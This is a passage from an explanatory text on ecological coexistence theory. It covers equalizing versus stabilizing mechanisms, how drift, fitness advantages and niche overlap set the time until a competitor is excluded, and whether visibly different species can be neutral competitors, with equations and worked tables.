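The same reasoning applies to Tilman's rule for species that share a single resource. In another passage that Norris-Tull quotes, Chesson stressed that the lowest resource level at which a species can persist depends on more than how well it extracts the resource, because a plant must also grow fast enough to replace the tissue it loses to death and grazers. A plant that grows well on scarce nitrogen but loses many leaves to grazers may therefore need nearly as much nitrogen as a slower, better-defended one. If one plant can persist at 5.0 units and the other needs 5.1, the first eventually draws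 the soil down to 5.0, and the second can no longer replace its losses. If the difference were 3 units, the same plant would win sooner.

Adler and colleagues cite a trade-off in species' ability to draw down two essential soil resources as an example of a stabilizing mechanism. Suppose nitrogen limits one species, phosphorus limits the other, and each uses up mostly the nutrient that limits it. When the first species is common, nitrogen becomes scarce, which holds back the first species more than the second. Phosphorus remains plentiful, so the second species can increase. The reverse happens when the second species becomes common. Each species therefore does better when it is rare, even though nothing has made the two more equal.

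Chesson described this as a feedback loop between a species and its own resource, which requires the species to both depend heavily on the resource and deplete it. If the species that needed nitrogen used up mostly phosphorus, and the other did the reverse, each would harm its competitor more than itself, and whichever became common first would keep the other out.

It is not always obvious whether a trade-off is equalizing or stabilizing. Barabás and colleagues describe a study in which Simon Stump and Chesson examined a trade-off between competing well and avoiding predators. They found that it mainly changed which species won and created little advantage for the rare one, although one might expect it to protect both species because each has its own strength.

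### When a smaller fitness gap prevents exclusion

Chesson thought equalizing mechanisms could help species coexist. A large fitness difference can cancel the effect of a stabilizing mechanism, and an equalizing mechanism can reduce the difference enough for stabilization to succeed. Among the six plant pairs, E and F have the same competition coefficients, so moving from F to E changes only the offspring numbers, from 12.8 and 7.2 to 11.9 and 8.1. This raises the multiplier of species 2 when rare from 0.96 to 1.16, and exclusion becomes stable coexistence.

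Making the same change to pair D, which has no stabilization, raises the multiplier from 0.56 to 0.68. Species 2 then declines by 32 percent a year instead of 44 percent, but it still disappears.

| Offspring numbers | No stabilization | Effect of each species on the other at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 and 7.2 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 11.9 and 8.1 | 0.68 | 1.16 |

The table also shows that stabilizing mechanisms sometimes only delay exclusion. Adding stabilization to the first row raises the multiplier from 0.56 to 0.96, so species 2 still disappears, but much more slowly. In models of unstable coexistence, species persist together for a long time while diversity slowly decays. Ecologists had built these models almost entirely on equalizing mechanisms, but Chesson thought they would be more robust with some stabilization too, even if it was too weak to make the community fully stable.

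Equalizing and stabilizing mechanisms can both delay exclusion, but their effects differ as they become stronger. In this model, any species that can live alone will recover from rarity if its competitor affects it weakly enough. An equalizing mechanism working alone can raise the weaker species' multiplier to 1 at most, and only when the two species are exactly equal.

Near-equality greatly reduces the stabilization needed. In the plant model, species 2 recovers from rarity if species 1's effect on it, as a fraction of species 1's effect on itself, is less than $(\lambda_2 - 1)/(\lambda_1 - 1)$. For pair C that limit is about 0.96, so reducing the effect by 5 percent would let species 2 recover. For pair D the limit is about 0.53, so the effect must fall by almost half. An equalizing mechanism can therefore make an inadequate niche difference sufficient, provided the niche difference exists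 and the mechanism does not change it.

Whether a process is equalizing or stabilizing can depend on the setting. Most seeds fall near the parent, so the better competitor does not reach every site that suits it, and weaker species win some sites by default. Hubbell argued that this limited dispersal makes a superior species displace others more slowly. Adler and colleagues add that it can also contribute to stable coexistence, for instance when the environment varies from place to place. Limited dispersal may therefore delay exclusion in a uniform field but help prevent it in a patchy one.

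In 2007 Adler and colleagues judged that ecologists did not know where real communities fell among the six cases. They considered exact neutrality unlikely because species are not identical, and they ruled out pair D for diverse communities because it loses species so quickly. That left communities of nearly equal species with little stabilization, unequal species with strong stabilization, or nearly equal species with strong stabilization. Making the species more equal would only delay exclusion in the first kind of community if it had no stabilization, but could prevent exclusion in the second.

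### When one change alters both terms

So far each example has changed either the fitness gap or the niche difference and left the other alone. Even the plant model does not separate the two completely, because the stronger species' offspring number $\lambda_1$ appears in both factors. This is why the stabilizing factors of E and F differ slightly although their competition coefficients are identical. Song and colleagues argue that this problem is far more serious in models that represent what animals eat.

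They used MacArthur's model and arranged the foods along a line, such as seeds from small to large. Each species eats mostly the seeds near its preferred size, and its consumption falls off on either side in a bell curve of width $\sigma$. The supply of seeds follows another bell curve, centered on zero and with width $\omega$. If the species prefer sizes $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, niche overlap and the fitness ratio become

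$$\rho = \exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} = \exp\left(\frac{\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2}{2(\sigma^2+\omega^2)}\right)$$

Overlap depends on how far apart the two preferences are, and each species' fitness depends on how close its preference is to zero, where seeds are most plentiful. A species that changes its diet therefore changes both.

The table below uses $\sigma = 1$ and $\omega = 2$. Species 1 prefers size 1, and species 2 prefers the same size or a larger one. The third column gives $1/\rho$, the largest fitness ratio that the overlap allows.

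| Size that species 2 prefers | Overlap | Largest fitness ratio for coexistence | Actual fitness ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Drift alone decides |
| 1.05 | 0.9994 | 1.0006 | 1.010 | Species 2 disappears |
| 1.1 | 0.9975 | 1.0025 | 1.021 | Species 2 disappears |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 1.35 | Species 2 disappears |
| 2.5 | 0.57 | 1.76 | 1.69 | Both species persist |

Suppose species 2 shifts its diet from 2.5 to 2, where seeds are more plentiful. The shift is equalizing because it lowers the fitness ratio from 1.69 to 1.35. But it also makes the two species eat more of the same seeds, so species 2, which had coexisted stably with its competitor, now disappears.

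Nearly equal species need very little stabilization, but the rows near the top show that there is still a limit to how similar species can be and coexist stably. When the difference in preferred size halves from 0.1 to 0.05, the fitness gap also halves, from 2.1 to 1.0 percent, but the gap that the overlap permits falls to a quarter, from 0.25 to 0.06 percent. As species become more similar, their niche difference therefore becomes smaller relative to what they need to coexist.

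Song and colleagues show that this follows from the shape of the overlap curve. The curve is smooth and peaks when the species are identical, so it is flat there and a small difference between the species barely lowers overlap. Fitness usually has no peak at that point, so it changes in proportion to the difference. In the example, species 2 must prefer a size above about 2.33 to persist, unless its preference shifts in the other direction. If the species differ, but not by enough, the weaker one disappears. The exception in this model is when one species prefers exactly the most plentiful food.

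Barabás and colleagues reached the same result with the many-species definitions, in which stabilization shrinks with the square of the difference between two similar species, while their fitness terms shrink only in proportion to it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that in small populations chance may outweigh the tiny fitness differences between very similar species, which then behave almost neutrally but still do not coexist stably.

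Song and colleagues found that overlap and fitness could vary separately only under strict mathematical conditions, and they obtained similar results in other models of resource competition. They argue that a weak correlation between the two in field data would not prove them independent, because strong links in opposite directions can cancel out.

The evidence for interdependence is strongest for changes in diet. Song and colleagues' general formulas also include each species' death rate from causes other than food shortage, and this rate affects only fitness. If a disease begins to kill more of the stronger species without changing what either species eats, the fitness ratio moves toward 1 and overlap stays the same. Song and colleagues derived their strict conditions from a version of the model that sets these death rates to zero, which removes the simplest way to equalize two species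 without changing their niches. They would probably reply that a real environmental change rarely affects only one thing, which is plausible but varies from case to case.

The objection does not change the conclusion that nearly equal species without stabilization cannot coexist indefinitely. If anything, it rules out the possibility that a tiny niche difference might have let them coexist. But it does weaken the claim that equalizing mechanisms can turn exclusion into coexistence when some stabilization exists, because whatever narrows the fitness difference may also reduce the niche difference that coexistence requires.

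### What the two terms cannot tell us

Barabás and colleagues concluded that the terms "stabilizing" and "equalizing" are useful "when used judiciously" and listed several ways ecologists had misused them. One is to treat a community's average stabilization as a measure of whether each species will persist. If two species have scaled growth rates when rare of 10 and 10, the average is 10 and both recover. If the rates are 21 and −1, the average is still 10, but the second species dies out.

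A species' fitness advantage depends on its competitors, so it is also a mistake to treat it as a fixed property like body length. In a community that works like the game of rock, paper, scissors, the species that plays rock has a positive fitness term against scissors and a negative one against paper. The ranking can be ambiguous even with the same competitors. Suppose two species share two foods and each specializes on one of them. If we imagine that only the first food matters, its specialist is fitter and the second food provides the stabilization, but the roles reverse if we imagine that only the second food matters. Barabás and colleagues hold that both descriptions are correct. While the species coexist, both have a long-term growth rate of zero, and we can ask which is superior only when stabilization is absent.

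Three species can fail to coexist even when they have equal fitness and each limits itself more than it limits any other. Barabás and colleagues placed three species at equal distances along a line of traits, with competition weaker between species further apart. At one possible spacing, neighbors compete 94 percent as strongly as members of the same species, and the outer two compete 37 percent as strongly. If the middle species has 1.22 times the outer species' growth rate without competition, none of the three has a fitness advantage under the many-species definition. But the middle species can keep out both outer ones when it arrives first, and it cannot enter a community where both already live, because their combined pressure is too great. All three therefore decline when rare. To predict coexistence, an ecologist must check the whole community instead of each pair.

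Barabás and colleagues' most basic criticism is that stabilization and fitness terms are summary statistics. Under the many-species definitions, ecologists can calculate these terms only from the invasion growth rates, so the terms add no information to those rates. Saying that species coexist when stabilization overcomes their fitness disadvantages therefore means only that every species grows when rare. Song and colleagues similarly regard the two terms as combined effects of the underlying biology. For example, a change in diet that leaves each species limited by a different food causes both the added stabilization and the coexistence, rather than causing coexistence through stabilization.

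This criticism also limits what Chesson's conclusion can establish. The conclusion follows from algebra, so no field experiment could refute it. If neither of two species gains anything from being rare, reducing the fitness gap cannot make both of them recover from rarity. This holds whether or not the two terms vary independently. But the algebra cannot show whether a particular change in a particular place leaves the species without any advantage when rare, because a change that looks purely equalizing may also lower or raise overlap. An ecologist can test this without separating the terms, by measuring how each species grows when rare, before and after the change. If the weaker species goes from losing 44 percent a year to losing 4 percent, the change has delayed its exclusion, whichever term was responsible.

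## How much time does near-equality buy?

An equalizing mechanism that halves a competitor's advantage roughly doubles the time before the weaker species disappears. This gain is limited, because chance eventually removes one of two species even if they are exactly equal. In a closed community of 1,000 individuals, this takes at most about 690 generations on average, and equalizing mechanisms alone cannot extend the average beyond that. The limit is proportional to community size, so it is about 690,000 generations for a million individuals.

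### A steady advantage

Suppose two species with completely overlapping niches share a community of fixed size $N$. A generation is the time the community takes to replace $N$ individuals. Each generation, the stronger species multiplies faster than the weaker one by a factor of $e^s$. For small $s$, this factor is close to $1+s$, so an $s$ of 0.01 is an advantage of about 1 percent.

Let the weaker species' odds be its number of individuals divided by the stronger species' number. Crowding slows both species equally, so only the advantage changes the odds, which shrink by the same factor in every generation:

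$$\text{odds after } t \text{ generations} = \text{odds at the start} \times e^{-st}$$

If the species start with equal shares, the odds start at 1. The weaker species is down to its last individual when the odds reach $1/(N-1)$, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln(N-1)}{s}$$

generations. For 1,000 individuals and an advantage of 1 percent, $t$ is about 690. An advantage of 0.1 percent makes it ten times as long, because $t$ is inversely proportional to $s$.

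The size of the community matters much less. Every thousandfold drop in the odds takes the same time, so exclusion takes only twice as long in a community of a million as in one of 1,000. *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas* (2009) likewise concludes that a larger population does not prolong coexistence much when one type of competitor declines steadily.

### Exactly equal species

If neither species has an advantage, only drift changes their shares. Let $\tau(x)$ be the average number of generations until one species is gone when the first species has a share $x$ of the community. As in the isolated forest plot, each death raises the share by $1/N$ with probability $x(1-x)$ and lowers it by the same amount with the same probability. One death takes $1/N$ of a generation, so the expected time remaining must shrink by that amount, on average, with each death. For a large community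 this gives

$$\tau''(x) = -\frac{N}{x(1-x)}$$

Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion in a population*, use the same equation for two species with complete overlap. Coexistence has already ended when $x$ is 0 or 1, so $\tau$ is zero at both ends, and the solution is

$$\tau(x) = -N\,[\,x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\,]$$

Two equal species that start with equal shares of a closed community of $N$ individuals coexist for an average of $N \ln 2$ generations, or about $0.69N$. If trees live for a century on average, two such species would coexist in a closed stand of 1,000 trees for about 69,000 years.

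The formula also works for one species against all the others combined, and then gives the average time until that species either disappears or takes over.

| Share at the start | Average time | $N$ = 1,000 | $N$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | $0.69N$ | 690 | 690,000 |
| 10 percent | $0.33N$ | 330 | 330,000 |
| 1 percent | $0.056N$ | 56 | 56,000 |
| One individual | about $\ln N + 1$ | 8 | 15 |

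Equality therefore delays exclusion for a long time when a species is common, but hardly at all when it is very rare. *Extinction time distributions of populations and genotypes* (2023) derives the same contrast for genetic variants. The time grows in proportion to $N$ for a variant that starts with a sizable share, but only with the logarithm of $N$ for one that starts as a single individual. Although the average is eight generations, most single individuals leave no descendants after a few generations, while about one in 1,000 founds a line that takes over the whole community. According to *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012), this takeover takes $N-1$ generations on average.

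The factor of 0.69 applies when individuals die one at a time, as in Hubbell's model. In annual plants, which all die at the end of the year, the factor is about 1.39. Drift is slower because individuals differ only in how many offspring they leave and not also in how long they live. *Asymmetric Variability* (2025) finds that when two species differ in how much chance affects their reproduction, they coexist for less time as the variability of either one rises.

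Counting steps instead of generations can also mislead. *Population Density as an Equalizing (or Misbalancing) Mechanism for Species Coexistence* (Guariento 2013) models two equal species, with every step replacing an individual of one with an individual of the other. Starting from equal shares, a community of 1,000 individuals loses a species after 250,000 steps on average, compared with about 690,000 deaths in the model above. The model above takes more deaths because, once one species is rare, the common species mostly replaces its own dead, which leaves the abundances unchanged.

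### When chance outweighs the advantage

Real competition involves both an advantage for one species and chance. The next table compares how long exclusion takes with the advantage alone, with chance alone, and with both together, starting from equal shares. The last column gives the probability that the weaker species wins.

| $N$ | $s$ | $Ns$ | Advantage alone | Drift alone | Both together | Weaker species wins |
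|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 69 | 690 | 52 | almost never |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 690 | 690 | 320 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 6,900 | 690 | 680 | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 140 | 690,000 | 120 | almost never |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,400 | 690,000 | 980 | almost never |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 690,000 | 7,500 | almost never |

The smooth calculation always overstates the time, because it lets the weaker species dwindle to exactly one individual. In practice a run of bad luck finishes it off earlier, once it has fallen to roughly $1/s$ individuals. With a 1 percent advantage, for example, chance takes over at about 100 individuals. When $Ns$ is well above 10, the combined time is close to

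$$t \approx \frac{\ln(Ns) + 0.58}{s}$$

which still grows with the logarithm of $N$.

The product $Ns$ also determines whether the winner depends mainly on the advantage or on chance. By Guariento's formula, the odds that the stronger species wins from equal shares are $e^{Ns/2}$ to 1, which is about 148 to 1 at an $Ns$ of 10 but only 1.6 to 1 at an $Ns$ of 1. Drift governs the outcome only when $Ns$ is about 1 or less. That requires an advantage of at most about 0.1 percent among 1,000 trees, and about one part in a million among a million trees.

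An equalizing mechanism can delay exclusion only so much in a small community. With 1,000 individuals, cutting the better competitor's advantage from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the time to exclusion from 320 to 680 generations, and removing the rest of the advantage adds only about a dozen more. In a community of a million, the cut from 1 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies the time by more than seven, and further cuts keep lengthening it until the species are almost perfectly equal.

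Chance can shorten coexistence sharply when populations are tiny. *Determinism vs. stochasticity in competitive flour beetle communities* (2024) simulated the kind of beetle Park had kept in closed containers, starting with four adults of each species. Both species were still present at the tenth generation in 25 percent of the runs. Without randomness in births and deaths, the figure was 75 percent.

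A weaker species can also win if it starts out much more common. Suppose each contest for a place favors the stronger species by 1 percent, and the weaker species starts with 90 percent of the individuals. Guariento's formula gives the weaker species an 85 percent chance of winning in a community of 100, 37 percent in a community of 1,000 and about 0.005 percent in a community of 10,000. In a large community, it has an even chance only if the stronger species starts with about 70 individuals, however large the weaker species' population is. Guariento calls a head start an equalizing mechanism, but this stretches Chesson's term, because a head start changes neither species' fitness and its benefit disappears as the community grows.

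Antal and Scheuring proved in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that when a single individual's descendants take over the community, they take the same time on average whether they belong to the weaker or the stronger species. A competitive advantage changes how often each species takes over but leaves their average takeover times equal.

These times assume an advantage that stays constant from year to year. *Fluctuating growth rates link turnover and unevenness in species-rich communities* (2025) instead examines growth rates that vary at random, which can let a few species dominate even when all are equally fit on average.

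### What a small niche difference adds

Badali and Zilman studied what happens just short of complete niche overlap. They used the Lotka-Volterra equations with random births and deaths for two species that were equal in every respect. They started each community with both species equally common, at the equilibrium the equations predict without randomness, and calculated the average time until one species was lost. They solved the equations for the probability of every combination of abundances, because simulations would take impossibly long when losses are rare.

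They summarized the results with a formula in which the time is proportional to

$$K^{\,g(\rho)}\, e^{\,f(\rho) K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of individuals that either species would have alone, and $f$ and $g$ are numbers that depend on niche overlap $\rho$. When overlap is complete, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 1, so the time grows linearly with $K$, as it does under drift. When the species do not compete, $f$ is 1 and the time is about $e^K/(2K)$. $f$ falls smoothly as overlap increases and reaches zero only when overlap is complete. Any niche difference, however small, therefore makes the time grow exponentially with $K$ once the community is large enough.

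Badali and Zilman compare the community to a ball in a bowl. The tendency of each species to recover when rare rolls the ball back to the center, and random births and deaths shake it. A species is lost only when a rare run of shocks carries the ball over the rim, and the average wait for such a run grows exponentially with the depth of the bowl. They estimate the depth as

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2(1+\rho)}\,K$$

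At an overlap of 0.99 and a $K$ of 1,000 the depth is about 2.5. At an overlap of 0.9 it is about 26.

The table gives the average time from equal shares when $K$ is 1,000. Both species are equally fit, so only niche overlap changes.

| Niche overlap | Average generations until a species is lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 690 |
| 0.999 | 750 |
| 0.99 | 1,800 |
| 0.9 | more than 100 billion |

When niche overlap $\rho$ is nearly complete, coexistence time relative to pure drift depends on the product $K(1-\rho)$, much as the balance between chance and an advantage depends on $Ns$. When this product is 1, the niche difference adds 8 percent to the time. At 10 it multiplies the time by about 2.6, and at 100 the species coexist for all practical purposes. In a community of a million, an overlap of 0.9999 is low enough to bring the product to 100.

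*The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas* and *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010) classify competition models by which of three very different effects community size has.

| Two species with | How the time grows with community size | 1,000 individuals | 1,000,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap and a 1 percent advantage | With the logarithm | 320 | 980 |
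| Complete overlap and equal fitness | In proportion | 690 | 690,000 |
| Overlap of 0.99 and equal fitness | Exponentially | 1,800 | a number with more than 1,000 digits |

In a community of 1,000, the longest of the three times is less than six times the shortest, but in a community of a million they are far apart. Recent theory still uses the same laws. For example, *Competitive Lotka-Volterra systems with random catastrophes* (2026) takes the logarithm of community size as the typical extinction time of a declining population. In *Selection Rules for Species Coexistence in a Hierarchical May-Leonard Model* (2026), simulations of several competing species on a grid ended with a single survivor at sizes of 50, 100 and 200. At 500 and 800, several species persisted under conditions where the smooth equations predicted coexistence.

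Badali and Zilman's exponential law holds only in large communities. They found that in very small communities, one of two species with incomplete overlap can even go extinct sooner than it would if the two were neutral. When they gave one species an advantage, the exponential growth persisted, though it could be much weaker. The niche difference also helps a newcomer much less than it helps an established species. In a large community, a single immigrant has only about a $1-\rho$ chance of becoming as common as the resident. At an overlap of 0.99 that is 1 percent, although both species would coexist almost indefinitely once established.

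Capitán, Cuenda and Alonso (2016), in *Stochastic competitive exclusion leads to a cascade of species extinctions*, express the same limit as a stricter condition on overlap. In their model of two equally fit species with a trickle of immigration, the long-run distribution of abundances has a peak at coexistence only if

$$\rho < 1 - \frac{4(r^+ - \mu)}{K(r^+ - r^-)}$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the birth and death rates without crowding and $\mu$ is the rate of immigration. With $r^+ = 50$, $r^- = 35$, $\mu = 1$ and a $K$ of 25, the limit is about 0.48, compared with 1 in the smooth equations. If $K$ rises to 1,000, the limit rises to about 0.99.

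Chance also changes how a community of three equal species loses species as competition strengthens. In the deterministic equations, all three persist until overlap exceeds 1, and then two disappear at once. With random births and deaths, the most likely number of species falls from three to two and then to one or none.

Stabilization also lengthens species' lifetimes in communities where new species arise. Pigolotti and Cencini (2013), in *Species abundances and lifetimes*, added to the neutral model a single parameter that makes common species reproduce less. Stronger stabilization raised both the number of species and the average time each one lasted. They also cite earlier simulations in which small fitness differences in an otherwise neutral model greatly reduced diversity, as expected from the logarithmic law.

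### Ninety pairs of Californian plants

The theory leaves open how long competitors with realistic differences would coexist. Invasion growth rates cannot answer this directly because, as Johnson and Hastings (2022) note in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, the calculation assumes infinitely many individuals. Schreiber and colleagues tested how well these rates predict coexistence times in finite communities.

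Schreiber and colleagues applied their annual-plant model with random offspring numbers to 90 pairs from a field experiment with 18 species of annual plants on California's serpentine soils. Researchers had sown each species among competitors at different densities and counted the seeds it produced. The model's estimates of each species' offspring number without competition and its sensitivity to each competitor came from these counts. The deterministic version of the model predicted exclusion for 82 pairs and coexistence for only eight.

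For each pair they calculated what they call the intrinsic coexistence time. This is the average time to the first loss of a species, starting from a community in which both species have already persisted long enough that their past no longer affects their abundances. Their simulations ran for up to 10 million years. Whenever a species died out, the program reset the community to a random earlier state from the same run and continued. The coexistence time was $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of years in which a species died out, so a $p$ of 0.005 gives 200 years.

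In the pairs with predicted exclusion, the coexistence time barely increased with community size. Schreiber and colleagues proved that it cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 - I_{\min}}$$

where $I_{\min}$ is the lower of the two invasion growth rates, written as a yearly multiplier. A multiplier of 0.5 limits the time to two years and one of 0.96 to 25. The great majority of the 82 pairs lasted less than five years.

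These figures are much shorter than the times from equal shares because the calculation starts when the weaker species is already rare, as it usually is if it has survived for a long time. For pair C, the nearly equal pair without stabilization in the earlier comparison of six plant pairs, the bound is 25 years for a community of any size. From equal shares, the weaker species would last about 125 years among 1,000 plants and about 300 years among a million. Most of the time that near-equality adds comes from the slow decline of a common species, which the intrinsic coexistence time leaves out. The intrinsic coexistence time is therefore a poor estimate of how long a species that is now abundant will last, but a reasonable one for a species that competition has already made scarce.

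The starting point matters much less when both species recover from rarity. *Fixation and Fluctuations in Two-Species Cooperation* (2021) explains why with a model of two types that benefit from each other. The population soon moves to its balance point from almost any start, so the time until one type is lost is nearly the same.

In the eight pairs with predicted coexistence, the time rose exponentially with community size and exceeded 1,000 years even in communities with only 10 individuals of the less common species. Schreiber and colleagues write that doubling the community quadruples the time, but an exponential law implies a much larger increase. If the time is proportional to $e^{cS}$, where $S$ is the community size and $c$ is a constant, doubling $S$ roughly squares the time, so 1,000 years would become about a million.

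The remaining comparisons used the community size of a small patch of habitat, with perhaps 20 individuals of the scarcer species. One pair had no extinction in 10 million simulated years, which left seven for analysis. The lower invasion growth rate explained about 60 percent of the variation in coexistence time, and the smaller of the two equilibrium population sizes explained about 34 percent. A simplified model that used both explained more than 99 percent, although it treated the two species' random fluctuations as independent. Seven pairs is a small sample, but 1,000 randomly generated pairs gave similar results.

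In five of the seven pairs, a larger fitness difference always shortened coexistence. In the other two, a larger difference sometimes lengthened coexistence, because the fitter species was also the less common one and so was at greater risk of dying out by chance. Increasing its advantage made it more common and reduced that risk, until the advantage became so large that it endangered the other species instead. An equalizing mechanism that narrowed the fitness gap in such a pair could therefore shorten coexistence, even though both species recover from rarity.

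When both species recover quickly from rarity, each persists for about $e^n$ years, where $n$ is its usual number of individuals. With 10 plants of each species, each would last about 22,000 years, and the two would coexist for about half that time. With 15 of one and 5 of the other, the scarcer species would last about 150 years.

Schreiber and colleagues compared two versions of a model and did not test the predicted times against real extinctions. They acknowledge that such a test would probably take hundreds to thousands of generations. The exponential law is a mathematical result, but the figure of 1,000 years depends on the estimated coefficients and on the plants' offspring numbers varying no more than the model assumes.

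### Slow exclusion and apparent coexistence

Carmel and colleagues propose that ecologists measure how quickly competitive exclusion happens, not only whether competitors coexist. Their exclusion rate is 1 divided by the expected time until one species is lost. Stable coexistence has a rate of zero in deterministic equations, and two neutral species in a large community have a rate close to zero, so the same scale covers both cases.

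They calculated the rate in a model of two species that share two resources. A species' competitive ability is the product of its consumption rates for the two resources, and its preference is the first rate divided by the second. Suppose species A consumes the resources at rates of 2 and 1, and species B at rates of 1 and 1.8. Their abilities are 2 and 1.8, so their competitive similarity is 0.9. Their preferences are 2 and about 0.56, so their overlap is 0.28. This measure of overlap differs from Chesson's $\rho$, so values of the two are not interchangeable.

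In almost every case, exclusion was faster when species' competitive abilities were less similar. More niche overlap had little effect except near the boundary between coexistence and exclusion. Exclusion was slow almost only when species had very similar competitive abilities, whatever their overlap, which agrees with the inverse relationship between exclusion time and competitive advantage.

Carmel and colleagues then linked the two kinds of similarity, since species with similar diets often have similar abilities too. In 1,000 randomly generated pairs, exclusion was fastest for moderately similar species and slow for both very similar and very different ones. They suggest this could explain why, in most surveys, closely related species live together more often than expected by chance, the opposite of what classical theory predicts. Related species may also share a place simply because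 they tolerate the same conditions, so the surveys cannot confirm this explanation. The pattern in exclusion times also depends on how overlap and ability vary together in nature, which Carmel and colleagues leave open.

Exclusion was faster when Carmel and colleagues added random births and deaths to the model. They ran 5,000 simulations for each combination of overlap and similarity, with the stronger species at an equilibrium of 2,000, 200 or 20 individuals. As the populations became smaller, the region of stable coexistence blurred and then disappeared. In the smallest populations, only species with low overlap persisted together for long, so similarity in ability no longer delayed exclusion much.

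They conclude that it is impossible to tell stable coexistence from very slow exclusion in real communities over finite periods. The claim holds for surveys that record which species are present, and often for surveys that count individuals. Suppose two species start with equal shares and one has an advantage of 0.1 percent. After 50 generations, which for trees means thousands of years, the weaker species' share has fallen by about 1.2 percentage points. In a community of 1,000, drift alone would typically move it by about 16 points, which hides the decline. In a community of a million, drift would move it by only half a point, so an observer who followed the community for that long could begin to see the trend.

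Ecologists can avoid the wait by measuring growth from rarity, but they need precise measurements when species are nearly equal. To distinguish a weaker species with a multiplier of 0.999 from one that barely recovers, they would need to know its growth to within about a tenth of a percent per generation.

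## Can species that differ visibly be equal competitors?

Species that look and live differently can be equal competitors only if their differences cancel out almost exactly. A species that lives longer, for example, must lose about as much by producing fewer seeds. Purves and Turnbull (2010), in *Different but equal*, argued that this is extremely unlikely, so a community of clearly different species needs stabilization to last. Their argument is strong for species that differ a lot, but it does not rule out drift among similar species, which are the main subject of later work on near-neutral communities.

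### The trade-off that neutrality requires

Plant species that grow side by side usually differ at least tenfold in traits such as growth rate, death rate and seed size. Purves and Turnbull expect that, without trade-offs, such variation would produce fitness differences of several orders of magnitude. Ecologists have often found that species with an advantage in one trait have a disadvantage in another, and defenders of neutral theory have taken this as a sign that the advantages and disadvantages cancel out.

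To test this idea, Purves and Turnbull changed Hubbell's model, in which each death opens one site for a newcomer, as little as possible. Each species $j$ has its own annual death rate $\mu_j$ and produces its own number of seeds per year, $\alpha_j$. When a tree dies and no immigrant takes its place, the probability that species $j$ captures the site is its share of all the seeds in the community:

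$$P_j = \frac{\alpha_j N_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k N_k}$$

The average lifespan is $1/\mu_j$, so a tree produces an average of $\alpha_j/\mu_j$ seeds in its life. This number is the species' fitness, because the model treats all seeds alike. A rare species that produces 2 percent more lifetime seeds than its competitor increases in abundance by about 2 percent per average tree lifespan.

Suppose a short-lived species produces 100 seeds a year for 10 years and a long-lived one produces 10 seeds a year for 100 years. Both produce 1,000 seeds, so neither has an advantage. All species are equal in this way if their death rates follow

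$$\mu_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{C}$$

where $C$ is the lifetime number of seeds that they share. When Purves and Turnbull simulated a community with this perfect trade-off, the abundance of each species drifted, and so did the average traits of the whole community. A neutral forest could therefore come to consist entirely of short-lived trees by chance.

### Three ways to break the trade-off

Nothing in biology makes the real trade-off follow this formula. A plant has limited carbon and nitrogen for roots, leaves and flowers, and natural selection pushes species toward the best combinations of lifespan and seed output that this budget allows. These combinations form a boundary whose shape depends on how much an extra gram of root or flower adds to lifespan or seed output. Purves and Turnbull saw no reason for this boundary to match the line of equal fitness, and they tried other shapes.

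One variant adds an exponent, so that the death rate is $\alpha_j^{\varphi}/C$. Species that produce more seeds still die younger, but lifetime seed production is proportional to $\alpha_j^{1-\varphi}$, which is the same for all species only if $\varphi$ is 1. If $\varphi$ is 0.9, a species with ten times the yearly seed output of another produces 26 percent more seeds over its lifetime, and if $\varphi$ is 1.1, the long-lived species has the advantage. In the simulations, one species, or a few with very similar seed output, rapidly excluded the rest.

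The exponent formula has the odd consequence that a plant with no seeds would live forever. A more plausible formula lets lifespan approach a maximum as seed output falls:

$$\text{lifespan} = \rho_{\max}\, e^{-\beta\alpha}$$

Suppose the maximum lifespan, $\rho_{\max}$, is 200 years and $\beta$ is 0.02. Species that produce 10, 50 and 100 seeds a year then live for about 164, 74 and 27 years, and produce about 1,640, 3,680 and 2,710 seeds over their lifetimes. The species that produces 50 seeds a year outcompetes the other two. No values of $\rho_{\max}$ and $\beta$ make all the species equal.

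The perfect formula also fails if the environment varies. Suppose storms kill an extra 1 percent of all trees each year, regardless of species. In the earlier example, the short-lived species' death rate rises from 10 to 11 percent, and its lifetime output falls from 1,000 seeds to 909. The long-lived species' death rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, and its output falls to 500. Poor soil or a long drought would have the same effect. The simulated communities again lost most of their variety in traits, and the species with the highest seed output won.

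Species remain equal competitors if a disturbance raises every species' death rate by the same proportion. Purves and Turnbull acknowledge this exception but think it unlikely. *The dominant–egalitarian transition in species-rich communities* describes a milder assumption, called time-averaged neutrality, in which each species' relative fitness fluctuates but the average is the same for all species. This allows good and bad years, but the storms in the example would still violate it because they always favor the short-lived species.

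The third change gives each species a random difference in performance, unrelated to its place on the trade-off. For example, two species might both produce 100 seeds a year but have death rates of 9.9 and 10 percent, which gives the first a 1 percent advantage. Species disappeared fastest in this version, and only a few lucky ones remained, because two species with nearly the same traits no longer have nearly the same fitness. In the other versions, a species very similar to the winner is nearly as fit, so it can last a long time.

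### How much inequality is too much?

In a closed community of 1,000 trees, drift outweighs an advantage of up to about 0.1 percent. If the species differ tenfold in seed output, the exponent $\varphi$ must then lie within about 0.0004 of 1. The tolerance is narrower in a larger community. A trade-off that looks nearly perfect on a graph could therefore be much too imperfect for neutrality.

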